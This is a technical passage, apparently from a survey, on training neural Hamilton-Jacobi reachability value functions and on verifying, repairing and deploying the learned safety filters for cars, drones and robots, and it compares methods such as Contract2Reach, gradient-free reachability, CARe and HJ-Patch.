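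A filter can also reduce false-safe errors simply by rejecting more states. To test whether ConDR does only this, Givens and colleagues moved each network's threshold until it misclassified at most 1% of unsafe states, then compared the sizes of the unsafe sets. On Air3D, ConDR's unsafe set was 2% larger than the exact one and DeepReach's was 4% larger. On Air6D, ConDR's was 3.7% larger and DeepReach's 3.3%, so ConDR's boundary was no better placed there. The comparison did not test limits below 1%, although ConDR normally operates at error rates well below that.

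ConDR's advantage is clearer in the collision tests. On Air3D, DeepReach and MADR matched its zero collisions only by raising their thresholds to at least 0.03, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. On Air6D, ConDR had the fewest collisions at every threshold tested.

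## Learning from time steps instead of derivatives

Most of the repairs in the previous section keep the residual in the loss, so they still test V by its slopes at single points. A false solution fails the viscosity test only at its kinks, and a random point almost never lands on one. The recursion behind the equation avoids this problem because it compares the value at a state with the values at states the system can reach a short time later, which can lie on the other side of a kink.

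### What a time step can detect

In the dodge, where only the final margin counts, the recursion for a step of length Δ is

V(y, τ + Δ) = max over u of V(y + uΔ, τ)

where the sideways speed u lies between −1 and 1 m/s. The true solution, V = |y| + τ − r, satisfies this rule everywhere, including the bottom of the valley. From y = 0, a full dodge to either side leads to a point where V is higher by Δ, and V has to rise by exactly that amount.

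The false solution W peaks on the centre line, where its value rises at 3 per second. But no move from the centre line leads to a higher value of W, so the recursion requires W to stay constant there. The mismatch, divided by Δ, is 3 on the centre line and falls to zero at a distance Δ from it. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the band of mismatches is therefore 10 centimetres wide, and one in 60 random points on a 6-metre road lands in it. Training could shrink the residual of W by sharpening the crease, but that doesn't narrow this band.

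Time steps also make the true valley easier to fit. When a smooth network rounds off the valley, the derivative residual on the centre line is 1, however narrow the rounding. With time steps of 0.05 seconds and rounding over σ = 1 centimetre, the mismatch there is 0.16, and narrower rounding reduces it further. A smooth network can therefore make its largest mismatch small near V but not near W.

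Very short steps lose this advantage. On the same road, the mean squared mismatch of W equals the step length in seconds, so shortening the step from 0.05 seconds to a millisecond reduces the mismatch from 0.05 to 0.001. The ordinary residual corresponds to a step of zero.

### Monotone schemes

Grid solvers have long compared neighbouring values, but not every comparison produces the right kink. A simple slope estimate subtracts the left neighbour's value from the right neighbour's and divides by the distance between them. On the centre line of the dodge the two values are equal, so this estimate is zero, and the valley floor would stay where it is while its sides rise. A scheme that uses the higher of the two values raises the floor at the correct rate.

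The second scheme is *monotone*, which means that raising a neighbour's value never lowers the result. The first isn't, because raising the lower neighbour reduces the estimated slope. Barles and Souganidis proved in 1991 that a monotone scheme converges to the viscosity solution as its steps shrink, provided that

- its values stay within fixed bounds however small the steps are (stability),
- it approaches the original equation when one applies it to a smooth function (consistency), and
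- the equation obeys a comparison principle.

Monotonicity lets the viscosity test be applied on the grid. If a smooth function φ touches the computed solution from above at one grid point, then φ is at least as high as the computed values at the neighbouring points, so putting φ into the scheme cannot lower the result. This bounds how fast φ can rise with τ, and as the steps shrink, the bound becomes the viscosity condition for touching from above. Reversing the signs gives the condition for touching from below.

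A neural network can use such a scheme without a grid. Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Massucco (2024), in *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks*, evaluate the network at a random point and at neighbours a distance δ away along each axis, and train it to satisfy the scheme there. With eight variables, each point needs 17 evaluations. Their scheme, known as Lax–Friedrichs, uses the centred slope and adds smoothing. For the dodge it reads

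∂V/∂τ = |centred slope| + α (V(y + δ) − 2V(y) + V(y − δ)) / (2δ)

The smoothing term is positive at a valley and negative at a peak. At the false peak of W, it equals −3α. With α = 1, the scheme therefore requires W to fall at 3 per second there, but W rises at 3 per second, so the mismatch is 6 per second.

Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, a function solves the scheme whenever its slopes stay within a chosen bound and no small change in its values would reduce the loss to first order. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai, 2026) extends the result to a wider class of monotone schemes. These theorems are about functions, and Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues point out that a network with limited parameters can still get stuck without solving the scheme.

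Training can also be too slow for the theorem to help. Bokanowski and colleagues tested a one-dimensional problem whose solution is the distance to the nearer of two walls, adjusting the grid values directly, without a network. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the result after 100,000 iterations still had a spurious kink that curved the opposite way from the true peak. The loss was almost flat there, so gradient descent barely changed the values. When they started on a coarse grid and refined it in stages, training converged quickly even at small spacings.

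They train networks in the same way on problems with up to eight variables, halving the spacing three times from 0.1 to 0.0125. In one problem, which resembles a safety problem, a set drifts past a ball-shaped obstacle in eight dimensions, and the equation has the same two-term minimum as the one for V.

On a coarse grid, the smoothing that removes false kinks also blurs true ones. In the dodge, α = 1 reproduces the valley exactly. But a single α has to be large enough for the fastest motion anywhere in the state space, so most places get more smoothing than they need. With α = 2 and neighbours 0.1 metres away, the valley floor is 0.075 metres too high, and a filter on the centre line would start its dodge 0.075 seconds late. At a spacing of 0.0125 metres, the delay shrinks to about 0.009 seconds.

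### Contract2Reach

*Contract2Reach*, published in November 2026, combines a monotone scheme with the kind of repeated update that reinforcement learning uses. It divides the time remaining into *time slices* and learns one network for each. The method uses two step sizes. Δt_time separates neighbouring slices, and Δt_space is the length of a short simulated move within a slice. Replacing the time derivative in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a difference between slices, and the Hamiltonian with the change in V along the best short move, gives the update

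W(x) ← min( ℓ(x), (1 − β) V_done(x) + β max over u of W(x + f(x, u) Δt_space) )

β = Δt_time / (Δt_time + Δt_space)

W is the current guess for the new slice, and V_done is the finished slice with Δt_time less time remaining. The update is a contraction because W appears on the right-hand side with a weight of β, which is below 1. This holds even without the discount factor that moved the boundary in reinforcement learning.

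All the experiments use steps of 0.02 and 0.005 seconds, so β is 0.8. Four updates cut an old error by more than half, whereas the discounted recursion needs 69 updates at γ = 0.99. As both step sizes go to zero, the exact solution of the scheme converges to the true V. The proof consists of checking each of the Barles–Souganidis conditions, and it doesn't cover disturbances or network errors.

The contraction comes from averaging two values, which also blurs the horizon, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. Unrolling the update shows that each slice moves the system forward by a random number of short steps, four on average. Over a horizon of 1.2 seconds, this adds up to an average of 240 steps with a standard deviation of about 35, or about 0.17 seconds in either direction. On the doomed chain from the section on reinforcement learning, states would start to look safe about 240 steps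 before failure, which is where the horizon ends anyway, compared with 69 steps when γ = 0.99.

Training proceeds slice by slice, backwards in clock time:

1. Fit a network to ℓ, the value with no time remaining, and freeze it.
2. Start the next slice's network as a copy of the last one.
3. Simulate trajectories from sampled states, with controls chosen from the learned values. Use each trajectory to compute the update above, looking four short steps ahead.
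4. Compute a second target from the same trajectory. This *rollout target* is the smallest margin along the way, or the frozen network's value at the end if that is lower.
5. Train the network to match the smaller of the two targets.
6. After 30,000 iterations, freeze the network and go back to step 2.

Many of the starting states should lie where V changes sign. The program finds such points by taking one visited state that the network classifies as safe and one that it classifies as unsafe, then repeatedly halving the line between them. For the car at 20 m/s, a gap of 50 metres is safe and a gap of 34 metres is unsafe. Their midpoint, 42, is safe, the next midpoint, 38, is unsafe, and the one after that, 40, is the exact boundary. Points found this way make up 42% of the starting states, other visited states 28%, and uniformly drawn states the remaining 30%.

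### One update for the car

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, with two seconds remaining. To keep the numbers simple, we use longer steps, with Δt_space = 0.25 seconds and Δt_time = 1 second, which again gives β = 0.8. We also assume that the slice for one second remaining is finished and exact. That slice gives 12.5 metres at this state, and the new slice, for two seconds remaining, starts as a copy of it.

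In 0.25 seconds the gap shrinks to 25 metres, and the speed becomes 18.75 m/s with full braking, 20 with coasting or 21.25 with full acceleration. The copied values at these states are 8.75, 7.5 and 6.25, so braking is best. The update gives

min( 30, 0.2 × 12.5 + 0.8 × 8.75 ) = 9.5

For the rollout target, four braking steps bring the car to a gap of 11.9 metres at 15 m/s, where the finished slice gives −0.6. The smaller target is −0.6, but the correct value is zero because the car reaches the wall after exactly two seconds.

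Without the rollout target, repeated updates would settle at about 2.1 metres, which is too optimistic because the steps are long. With the step sizes from the experiments, the error at this state would be about 0.1 metres. The rollout target depends on the learned controls instead. If those controls made the car coast, the target would be −7.5, and taking the minimum would keep that error. Mistakes in the controls therefore make the filter more cautious.

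Such mistakes can still happen near a kink. The loss doesn't include the slopes of V, but the simulation still uses the sign of a slope to choose each control, and the slope is almost zero at the bottom of a rounded valley.

### Good volume, wrong boundary

*Contract2Reach* compares the method with DeepReach, MPC-guided DeepReach and Steer2Reach on three problems from the previous section: the vertical drone, the 13-variable quadrotor and the 40-variable publisher-subscriber system. None of them has a disturbance. In the publisher-subscriber system, the task is to reach a target, so a positive V means that the controller can reach it.

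Two of the measures use volumes estimated from a million random starting states. The overlap compares the states a network classifies as safe with the states its own controller keeps safe, and equals 1 if they match. The false-safe rate is the share of states classified as safe from which that controller fails. Neither measure compares V with the exact solution, so a poor controller with an equally pessimistic V can still score well.

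The other measures compare the predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional cross-sections through the state space. The program finds the distance from each point on the predicted boundary to the nearest point on the true boundary, and vice versa. It takes the 95th percentile of these distances, so that a few stray points don't decide the result, and averages the ten worst cross-sections. Distance alone may not reveal a missing or extra piece of boundary, so the program also counts the separate curves and reports how often the number is wrong.

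The table gives overlap and false-safe rate for each problem, then the boundary measures for the 40-variable system. Each method uses the learning rate that gave it the highest overlap.

| Method | Drone | Quadrotor | 40 variables | Boundary distance | Wrong curve count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.186 / 81.4% | 0.929 / 3.71% | 0.927 / 6.60% | 0.566 | 58% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 0.974 / 1.41% | 0.998 / 0.14% | 0.983 / 0.25% | 0.424 | 72% |
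| Steer2Reach | 0.953 / 2.58% | 0.950 / 0.20% | 0.968 / 2.53% | 0.553 | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.996 / 0.06% | 0.993 / 0.24% | 0.963 / 3.04% | 0.350 | 27% |

In the drone experiment, DeepReach classified almost the whole state space as safe. This fits the earlier result that, when there is no disturbance, false solutions can only overestimate safety. Contract2Reach had the best scores without using either of its safeguards (the smaller of two targets and bisection). Its boundary distance was 0.023, compared with 0.061 for MPC-guided DeepReach.

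The two kinds of measure rank the methods differently on the 40-variable system. MPC-guided DeepReach had the best overlap and the lowest false-safe rate, but it drew the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of the cross-sections and no boundary on 9%. Contract2Reach drew the wrong number on only 27%, but its false-safe rate was twelve times as high.

Both can be true because the cross-sections occupy almost none of the volume. On one of them, 36 of the 39 subscriber variables equal −0.75. A uniformly random state has all 36 within 0.1 of that value with probability 10⁻³⁶, so a million samples will almost certainly miss the region. Errors there matter only if the real system reaches those states. Counting curves can show that a boundary is wrong but not how dangerous the error is, because a tiny extra loop counts the same as a missing region.

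An exact boundary is available in 40 dimensions only because this system is unusually simple. Nothing influences the publisher variable, so its future is known from the start, and each subscriber can then be solved as a separate one-variable problem. The quadrotor has no such shortcut, and nobody has measured the boundary errors for it.

Averaging over several learning rates narrows the gap in curve counts to 52.0% and 36.8%. The paper presents Contract2Reach as less sensitive to the learning rate, and its boundary distances vary less than those of MPC-guided DeepReach. But in 40 dimensions its overlap varied more and had a lower average (0.922 compared with 0.980), because small learning rates made it miss narrow strips of the reachable set.

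### Choosing actions without a gradient

Contract2Reach needs slopes to choose its controls. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, from September 2026, presents a method that avoids slopes both in learning and in choosing controls, and that allows disturbances. The method applies to systems in which each control enters the dynamics linearly. In these systems, the best action in continuous time normally sets each control to one of its limits.

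For each control, the program simulates one time step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, with the other controls at a baseline setting, and keeps the limit that leads to the higher V. It does the same for each disturbance, but keeps the limit that leads to the lower V. A system with 39 controls needs 78 evaluations of V, instead of the 550 billion needed to test every combination of limits. A policy network then learns to imitate these choices, and training gives less weight to choices where the two values of V are nearly equal.

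This policy network rounds its output to the nearest combination of control limits, so even at the centre line of the dodge its output is to one side or the other, unlike that of a smooth actor. Probing one control at a time can still fail when the two sides are tied. If two thrusters both push a drone sideways, small errors in V could make one push left and the other right, leaving the drone in the middle.

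The method splits the horizon into *time windows*, each with its own value and policy networks, and trains the windows from last to first. Half of the training targets for V come from taking one step with the probed actions, and half come from short simulations with the policy network. Before freezing a window, the program runs a *rollout correction*. It simulates the policy to the end of the window, records the smallest margin or the next window's value, whichever is lower, and retrains V on the results. States that V misclassifies as safe, according to the simulation, get extra weight in this retraining.

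In the narrow-passage problem, two cars, described by ten variables in total, must pass a stranded vehicle from opposite directions within eight seconds, so one has to give way early. The full method succeeded in 99.7% of runs. The success rate fell to 65.6% without the rollout correction and to 9.3% with a single network instead of 16 windows.

The table compares the method with MPC-guided DeepReach and with reinforcement learning, which is represented by a reach-avoid method in the narrow passage and by ISAACS, which trains an adversary, in the other tests. The first two rows show the share of starting states from which each controller succeeded. The other rows show the share of states outside the true reachable set that each network misclassified as inside it.

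| Test | MPC-guided DeepReach | Reinforcement learning | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage, success | 2.5% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| Quadrotor gate, success | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| 40 variables, wrongly inside | 2.65% | 23.3% | 2.32% |
| 80 variables, wrongly inside | 2.12% | 25.6% | 2.10% |

With 40 and 80 variables, the results varied too much between training runs to show whether the gradient-free method or MPC-guided DeepReach is better. These rates also measure volume, so they could miss boundary errors like those the curve counts revealed.

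### A false-positive rate of 100%

In the narrow passage, the gradient-free method had a false-positive rate of 100% and MPC-guided DeepReach had 0%. These rates are correct but have little to do with safety, because the denominator is the number of starts from which a method's own controller failed. In this test the cars started at opposite ends of the road, facing their goals at low speed, so every start was safe with good driving. The gradient-free controller still failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, and V had classified all 286 starts as safe, so the rate was 100%. MPC-guided DeepReach had a rate of 0% because it classified no start as safe.

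The gradient-free method failed on 0.29% of the starts called safe. But the test contained no unsafe starts, so it can't show whether V would classify one as unsafe.

The denominator has the opposite effect for the quadrotor, which had to fly through a gate while staying within speed limits. Failure is unavoidable from most random starts because gravity soon pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit, so even a good controller has a low success rate. MPC-guided DeepReach's false-positive rate of 1.95% looks small because the denominator includes those starts. But the method called only about 2% of states safe, and its controller failed from more than nine in ten of them. The gradient-free method's controller failed from roughly 3.5% of the states it called safe, although its reported false-positive rate is 0.14%.

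The learned surfaces also look different. MPC-guided DeepReach uses a sine network, and its surface has ripples throughout the area around the gate. The gradient-free method can use a ReLU network because its loss doesn't use derivatives. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function, since the methods differ in many other ways.

### From simulation to a small car

In the racing experiments, the network takes a top-down image of the track, 128 pixels on each side, in place of the usual list of state variables. With the car's speed and a few other quantities, it has 16,390 inputs. It trained on 20 simulated tracks. The resulting filter simulates one step for each of a batch of candidate controls, rules out those that lower V too quickly, and picks the remaining one closest to the intended control.

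A controller that was deliberately tuned badly, driving at up to 10 m/s, crashed in 56% of trials on the training tracks and 48% on three new ones. With the filter, it had no crashes in 50 trials of 40 seconds and still averaged more than 9 m/s. Zero crashes in 50 trials is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 6% per trial.

After further training on smaller tracks, the filter ran on a physical model car on a track not used in its training. The car completed ten laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, it collided three times on the first lap. The system had a delay of about 50 milliseconds, and the physical car accepted different commands than the simulated one did. But the system also had a map from a slow first lap, and an external motion-capture system located the car. These trials test the whole system, and a filter with an inaccurate boundary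 can still pass them if it intervenes early enough.

### Limits to extreme actions and uniform sampling

Restricting actions to their limits does little harm at a valley, where the controller should move away from the middle, but at a peak the best action may be to stay on top. Suppose the vehicle in the dodge has to finish on the centre line and is already there. With steps of 0.05 seconds and only full left or full right available, it has to move 5 centimetres away and can return only on the next step, so it can't finish on the line if the number of steps is odd.

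Rapid switching usually keeps this loss small, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* proves that it vanishes as the steps shrink. When there is only a controller, the restriction can only make V too low. If a disturbance is restricted in the same way, however, the method may miss the worst one, which makes V too high. Adding a third probe at the middle of the range reduces the switching.

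Shrinking the steps is only a partial remedy, because the values the program compares become almost equal and errors in V can then reverse the choice. Errors can also build up over more updates. In the narrow passage, success fell from 99.7% with 0.05-second steps to 82.0% with 0.025-second steps. Steps of 0.125 and 0.15 seconds worked at least as well as 0.05. At 0.3 seconds, the controller succeeded from 79% of the starts, but none of them were safe according to V.

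The method also draws many of its training states from the entire state space. For the quadrotor at the gate, the best controller succeeded from fewer than 5% of uniformly drawn states, so most such samples are states from which no controller in the study could succeed. According to the paper, this will probably become a serious obstacle for robots that have many variables and that touch and push objects. The paper proposes collecting states from complete simulated episodes instead.

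## Checking and deploying a learned filter

Tests on random states understate the errors that matter most, because the states a system reaches in use aren't random. The least-restrictive filter does nothing while V is above zero, so task software that ignores safety can drive the system to the boundary, and the filter then keeps it there.

In the car example, gaps range up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s. Suppose the learned V is correct except in a band one metre deep just past the point of no return, where it is slightly positive. The band contains less than 1% of all states, so the network would do well in a random test. But a driver who keeps accelerating towards the wall crosses the band every time. The filter then brakes one metre too late, and the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

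In *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) deliberately introduced this kind of error in a two-variable cruise-control problem by altering an accurate value function only near part of the boundary. The filter then failed in 51% of test runs. After they repaired the function with a method described below, the filter failed in none.

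The failure rate also depends on the controller performing the task. In the same paper, a learned filter for a six-variable quadrotor failed in 2.3% of runs when a neural network flew the drone and in 57.3% when a standard linear controller did.

### Driving straight at an obstacle

A kink on the boundary also leaves the filter without a gradient where it needs one to choose an action. Borquez and colleagues demonstrate this with a *Dubins car*, a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and can only steer. Their car moves at 0.3 m/s and turns at up to 0.75 radians per second. Its planner has no information about an obstacle on the way to the goal, so the car drives straight at the middle of the obstacle.

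The car reaches the boundary at the tip of the unsafe region, where a hard left and a hard right both just avoid the obstacle. Turning the car slightly either way would raise V, so V has a local minimum at the current heading and no slope with respect to heading there.

The filter in this example searches the steering commands that keep V constant for the one closest to the intended command. Let a be the rate at which V falls if the car drives straight, and p the slope of V with respect to heading. Under a turn rate u, V changes at the rate −a + pu, so it stays constant when u = a/p. On either side of the valley, the exact V has a slope of size a/0.75, so the car turns at its full rate of 0.75. Borquez and colleagues tried the slope from each side, and the car passed the obstacle safely both times.

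If a smooth network halves the slope, the same formula gives 1.5 radians per second, twice the car's maximum. If the slope is zero, no turn rate works.

Borquez and colleagues also ran the filter with a DeepReach network, whose V has a slope everywhere, and the car again avoided the obstacle. The network's unsafe region enclosed the exact one, so the filter intervened early. Smoothing can't explain the larger region, because rounding off a valley raises V. Some other error must have lowered V, and another network's error might raise it instead. The example shows that a smooth V can work at a tie if it is also conservative, which is the condition Borquez and colleagues set for using one.

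*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) tests filters on a Dubins car, including one that corrects the steering gradually, using the gradient of an engineer-specified barrier function. This filter found no acceptable command in 13% of time steps, because the car was heading for the obstacle's centre and steering had no immediate effect on the barrier condition. The car collided in 1.2% of 2,000 runs. The lack of an acceptable command may not have caused all of these collisions, because the barrier also fails to account for the effect of new measurements.

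### What each kind of filter assumes about V

A filter that switches only at the boundary needs V to have the right sign and a gradient accurate enough there to pick the right override. Gradient errors elsewhere do no harm. A filter that corrects gradually requires V to fall at a rate no greater than γV, so it depends on the gradient at every state.

Borquez and colleagues prove that if the exact V has a gradient everywhere, the gradual filter allows at least one action at every safe state, for any γ. This is because the best action keeps V from falling.

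With a learned V, even the best action may let V fall at some rate e, the size of the residual at that state. The filter then has an acceptable action only where V is at least e/γ. On the rounded centre line of the dodge, raising γ from 1 to 10 lowers this minimum from 1 metre to 0.1 metres, but also lets the vehicle approach the boundary much faster.

Despite this weakness, Borquez and colleagues recommend gradual correction with a large γ. In their blimp simulation, the blimp slightly penetrated the obstacles under both boundary-switching filters but stayed clear of them under the gradual filter. However, gradual correction requires solving an optimisation problem at every time step.

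*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with critics trained by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot hand had to move a rubber duck through a series of target poses without dropping it. The table shows two of the paper's settings for the gradual filter.

| Filter | Targets reached | Targets with a drop | Average time to first drop |
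|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Hard switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |
| Gradual, milder | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Gradual, stricter | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |

Hard switching lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points and prevented few drops. The last row shows the method that Chuang and colleagues prefer, in which a network adds a correction to each action. Training rewards the network for each step on which the hand keeps hold of the duck, and reduces the reward for larger corrections. This filter doesn't use a threshold at V = 0 or follow a gradient. The comparison covers only one object, so it doesn't show that such corrections are better in general.

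### Raising the threshold until failures are rare

The simplest check on a learned V is to simulate its controller from many states and raise the filter's threshold until failures are rare. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal turned this into a statistical guarantee for DeepReach networks, and Borquez and colleagues used it on their rocket-landing network. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw N states at random from those where the learned V is positive.
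2. Simulate the learned controller from each state and record the failures.
3. Set the threshold δ to the highest learned V among the failures, and treat only states with V above δ as safe.

Suppose 1,000 simulations produce ten failures, and the highest learned value among them is 0.9. The threshold becomes 0.9. Some states above it may still fail, but they can make up more than a share ε of the distribution only if all 1,000 draws missed that share, which has probability at most (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this bound to 0.001 gives ε = 0.69%. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.69% of states drawn as in step 1 would exceed the threshold and still fail.

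An engineer who finds a threshold of 0.9 too cautious can lower it to 0.6 and accept two failures above it, which raises the bound to 1.1%. These bounds can be derived from *scenario optimisation*, which treats each sample as a constraint on δ, or from *conformal prediction*, which ranks the samples by their scores. Stronger guarantees need many more simulations, about 69,000 for a bound of 0.01% at the same confidence with no failures above the threshold.

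The guarantee covers a share of the states in a chosen distribution, so the filter can still fail at particular states. It also depends on the simulator being accurate and the simulated disturbance being as harmful as the real one can be.

In the dodge example, random sampling can miss a failure at the boundary. Suppose the samples cover a road 6 metres wide over the last four seconds before the barrier, and the network has rounded off the valley over σ = 0.1 metres. About 0.04% of the states it classifies as safe are then unsafe. Even with a perfect controller, 1,000 random draws miss all of these unsafe states about two times in three. When that happens, the threshold stays at zero and the bound of 0.69% is correct, but any vehicle that drives down the centre line and relies on this threshold hits the barrier.

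If a draw does land near the tip, the procedure raises δ across the whole state space, although the error is confined to a few centimetres around the centre line. One badly learned spot can therefore make the filter intervene too early everywhere.

### Proving that the safe set holds

A proof can cover every state, including the ones that samples miss. For a filter, it only has to show that every state with V above zero is outside the failure set and has an action that leads to another such state. V doesn't have to equal the true value function, so a network that rounds off a kink can still pass if it errs on the cautious side.

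In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), Yang, Hu and colleagues train networks to satisfy both conditions. They first fit V roughly, then search for *counterexamples* (states that violate a condition) and retrain on them in batches. When the search finds hardly any new ones, a solver either finds another counterexample or proves that none exists.

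The solver exploits the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. In principle it has to consider every combination of on and off units, and 64 units have about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, although it can rule out most of them in groups. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the on-off pattern between neighbouring states during training, which leaves fewer linear pieces to check. This penalty makes kinks harder to fit accurately, because a ReLU network can bend only where the pattern changes.

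They also make the search for counterexamples turn and follow the edge of the safe set when it gets close, which lets it take larger steps without leaving the set. Retraining tends to shrink the safe set, and in some of their experiments it made the set vanish. To counteract this, training raises V at states that satisfy the constraint and can enter the safe set in one step, since those states must be safe too.

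The method produced verified networks for all nine tasks in Cersyve-9, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues assembled from common control problems. The computation needed for the proof typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours. Most earlier methods handled fewer than four variables, and those that handled six took hours and produced small safe sets.

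The proof also applies only to a discrete-time model. It doesn't cover what happens between time steps or differences between the model and the real machine.

### Bounding the residual at every state

Another kind of proof limits how far the learned V can be from the true one. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) show that if the terminal error is at most ε₁ and the residual is at most ε₂ at every state and time, then V is wrong by at most

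ε₁ + ε₂ × (time remaining)

The false dodge solution W doesn't contradict this. Its residual is small only on average, so a strict bound on the largest residual excludes it.

Solanki and colleagues establish the bound with a solver that searches the whole continuous domain for a point where the residual is too large. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network with extra samples near that point and search again. Their example is a cart with two state variables, a one-second horizon and a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units.

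| Error bound attempted | Solver time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | counterexample found |
| 0.27, after retraining | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 s | counterexample found |

The best certified error, 0.243, is about an eighth of the range of the starting function over the plotted region. Reaching it took more than two and a half hours of solver time, and retraining couldn't reach the next target. Solanki and colleagues say the solver limits the network's size in practice.

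Kinks limit this method even with an unlimited solver. The following argument isn't in the paper. It starts from the dodge with a barrier of half-width r and a smooth network U that satisfies both bounds. The certified error after τ seconds is ε = ε₁ + ε₂τ.

As in the argument about ConDR, U has zero slope at its lowest point, which limits how fast its lowest value can rise, here to ε₂ per second. That value starts at no more than −r + ε₁, so after τ seconds it is at most −r + ε. The true V is at least τ − r everywhere, so U is too low by at least τ − ε at its lowest point. The certificate bounds the error by ε, so ε must be at least τ/2.

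With one second left, no smooth network can have a certified error below half a metre, and the barrier extends only one metre to each side. This kind of bound can therefore be tight only away from kinks, or for networks that can represent a kink exactly.

### Repairing the boundary on a grid

An engineer can also correct the learned V near its boundary instead of proving that it is already right. HJ-Patch, a method by Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, copies the learned values onto a grid and marks the points where V is close to zero. At each marked point, it calculates how fast V changes under the best action. If V falls even under that action, HJ-Patch lowers the value there and marks the neighbouring points that are also near the boundary. It stops when no marked points remain.

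For example, suppose the learned V for the car is 5 metres too high, but only at speeds between 19 and 21 m/s. At 20 m/s with a gap of 36 metres, the learned V is +1, so the filter would allow the state. Full braking brings the car to 19 m/s with 32.1 metres left, but it needs 36.1 metres to stop, so V there is −4. V therefore falls even under the best action, and repeated updates propagate the negative value back to the original state.

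If the procedure converges, it leaves the largest part of the original safe set in which the controller can keep the system forever, to within the accuracy of the grid. The method can't add safe states that the network wrongly excluded. Tonkens and colleagues tested it on two quadrotor models and compared it with updating the whole grid. The table gives the share of runs that failed under each of two task controllers.

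| Variables | Value function | Neural controller | Linear controller | Grid-point updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Learned | 66.1% | 52.7% | none |
| 4 | Patched | 4.4% | 4.2% | 7.3 million |
| 4 | Whole grid updated | 2.0% | 2.4% | 95 million |
| 6 | Learned | 2.3% | 57.3% | none |
| 6 | Patched | 0.5% | 0.7% | 16 million |
| 6 | Whole grid updated | 6.1% | 16.2% | 1.6 billion |

The remaining failures probably come from the coarse grids, which don't meet the conditions for the guarantee. In six dimensions, updating the whole grid gave more failures than patching, although it classified fewer states as safe. With the neural controller, updating the whole grid did worse than the original network. A coarse grid solution is therefore a questionable standard for judging a learned boundary.

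Patching also distorts the gradient of V. In the four-variable problem, it left V nearly flat in parts of the unsafe region, so the filter did little to steer a drone back after a slight violation. Tonkens and colleagues suggest replacing the patched V with the signed distance to the repaired boundary.

By one estimate, patching lets grid methods handle one or two more variables. The total is still far short of the 13 in a full quadrotor model, because patching still needs a grid around the boundary.

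In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) run such repairs while the robot is moving, for systems with up to four variables. They use HJ-Patch and a slower method, RefineCBF, which updates the whole grid and can also enlarge the safe set. The filter acts 50 times per second, while a parallel program updates V one to five times per second.

One of their simulations shows a common way to get the boundary wrong without any network, which is to take the smaller of two obstacles' values. A wheeled robot discovered two obstacles on its way, and an exact V was available for each obstacle alone. The smaller value can be too high because the best way round one obstacle can lead into the other, in which case both values are positive and no manoeuvre is safe. It was correct for the two walls of the corridor, where one plan was best for both, but it was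 too high between the obstacles, and the robot collided. HJ-Patch, running on an ordinary processor, avoided a collision in nine of ten runs.

In physical experiments, a quadcopter using RefineCBF avoided an obstacle hidden behind another in all ten trials, but crashed every time with a filter that ignored new observations. When a fan blew across a narrow passage, RefineCBF's updated filter succeeded in nine of ten trials and the other filter in none. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots, and the researchers simulated the obstacle and wind sensors. The trials show that updating the filter helps, but they don't measure how accurate its boundary was.

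Even a fast repair may come too late, because the robot may already be unable to avoid a collision when a new obstacle appears.

### A correct boundary and the wrong state

A filter also needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. Paudel and Borquez gave a filter for the Dubins car an accurate V from a grid but only a noisy estimate of the car's position and heading. The car still collided in 61.3% of runs. In a similar test with a learned V, a quadrotor collided in 70.8% of runs.

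Raising the threshold by a fixed amount can prevent these collisions, but the filter then intervenes even when the estimate is good. Paudel and Borquez instead make the uncertainty part of the state and treat unexpected measurements as a disturbance. With their more cautious setting, neither vehicle collided in 2,000 runs. The car's filter was active in 29% of time steps, compared with 49% for the fixed margin that also prevented every collision.

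The drawback is that the network has a larger problem to learn, since the car problem grows from three variables to nine. Paudel and Borquez did check part of a learned boundary, in the game between two aircraft. On a slice where the problem reduces to four variables, the overlap between the learned unsafe set and a grid solution was 0.92 to 0.95.

### Filters that work from camera images

A single camera image does not fully determine the car's state, because it does not show speed. A wall 30 metres away looks the same whether the car is parked or moving at 20 m/s, although V is 30 in the first case and −10 in the second. The filter therefore needs several images or a separate speed measurement.

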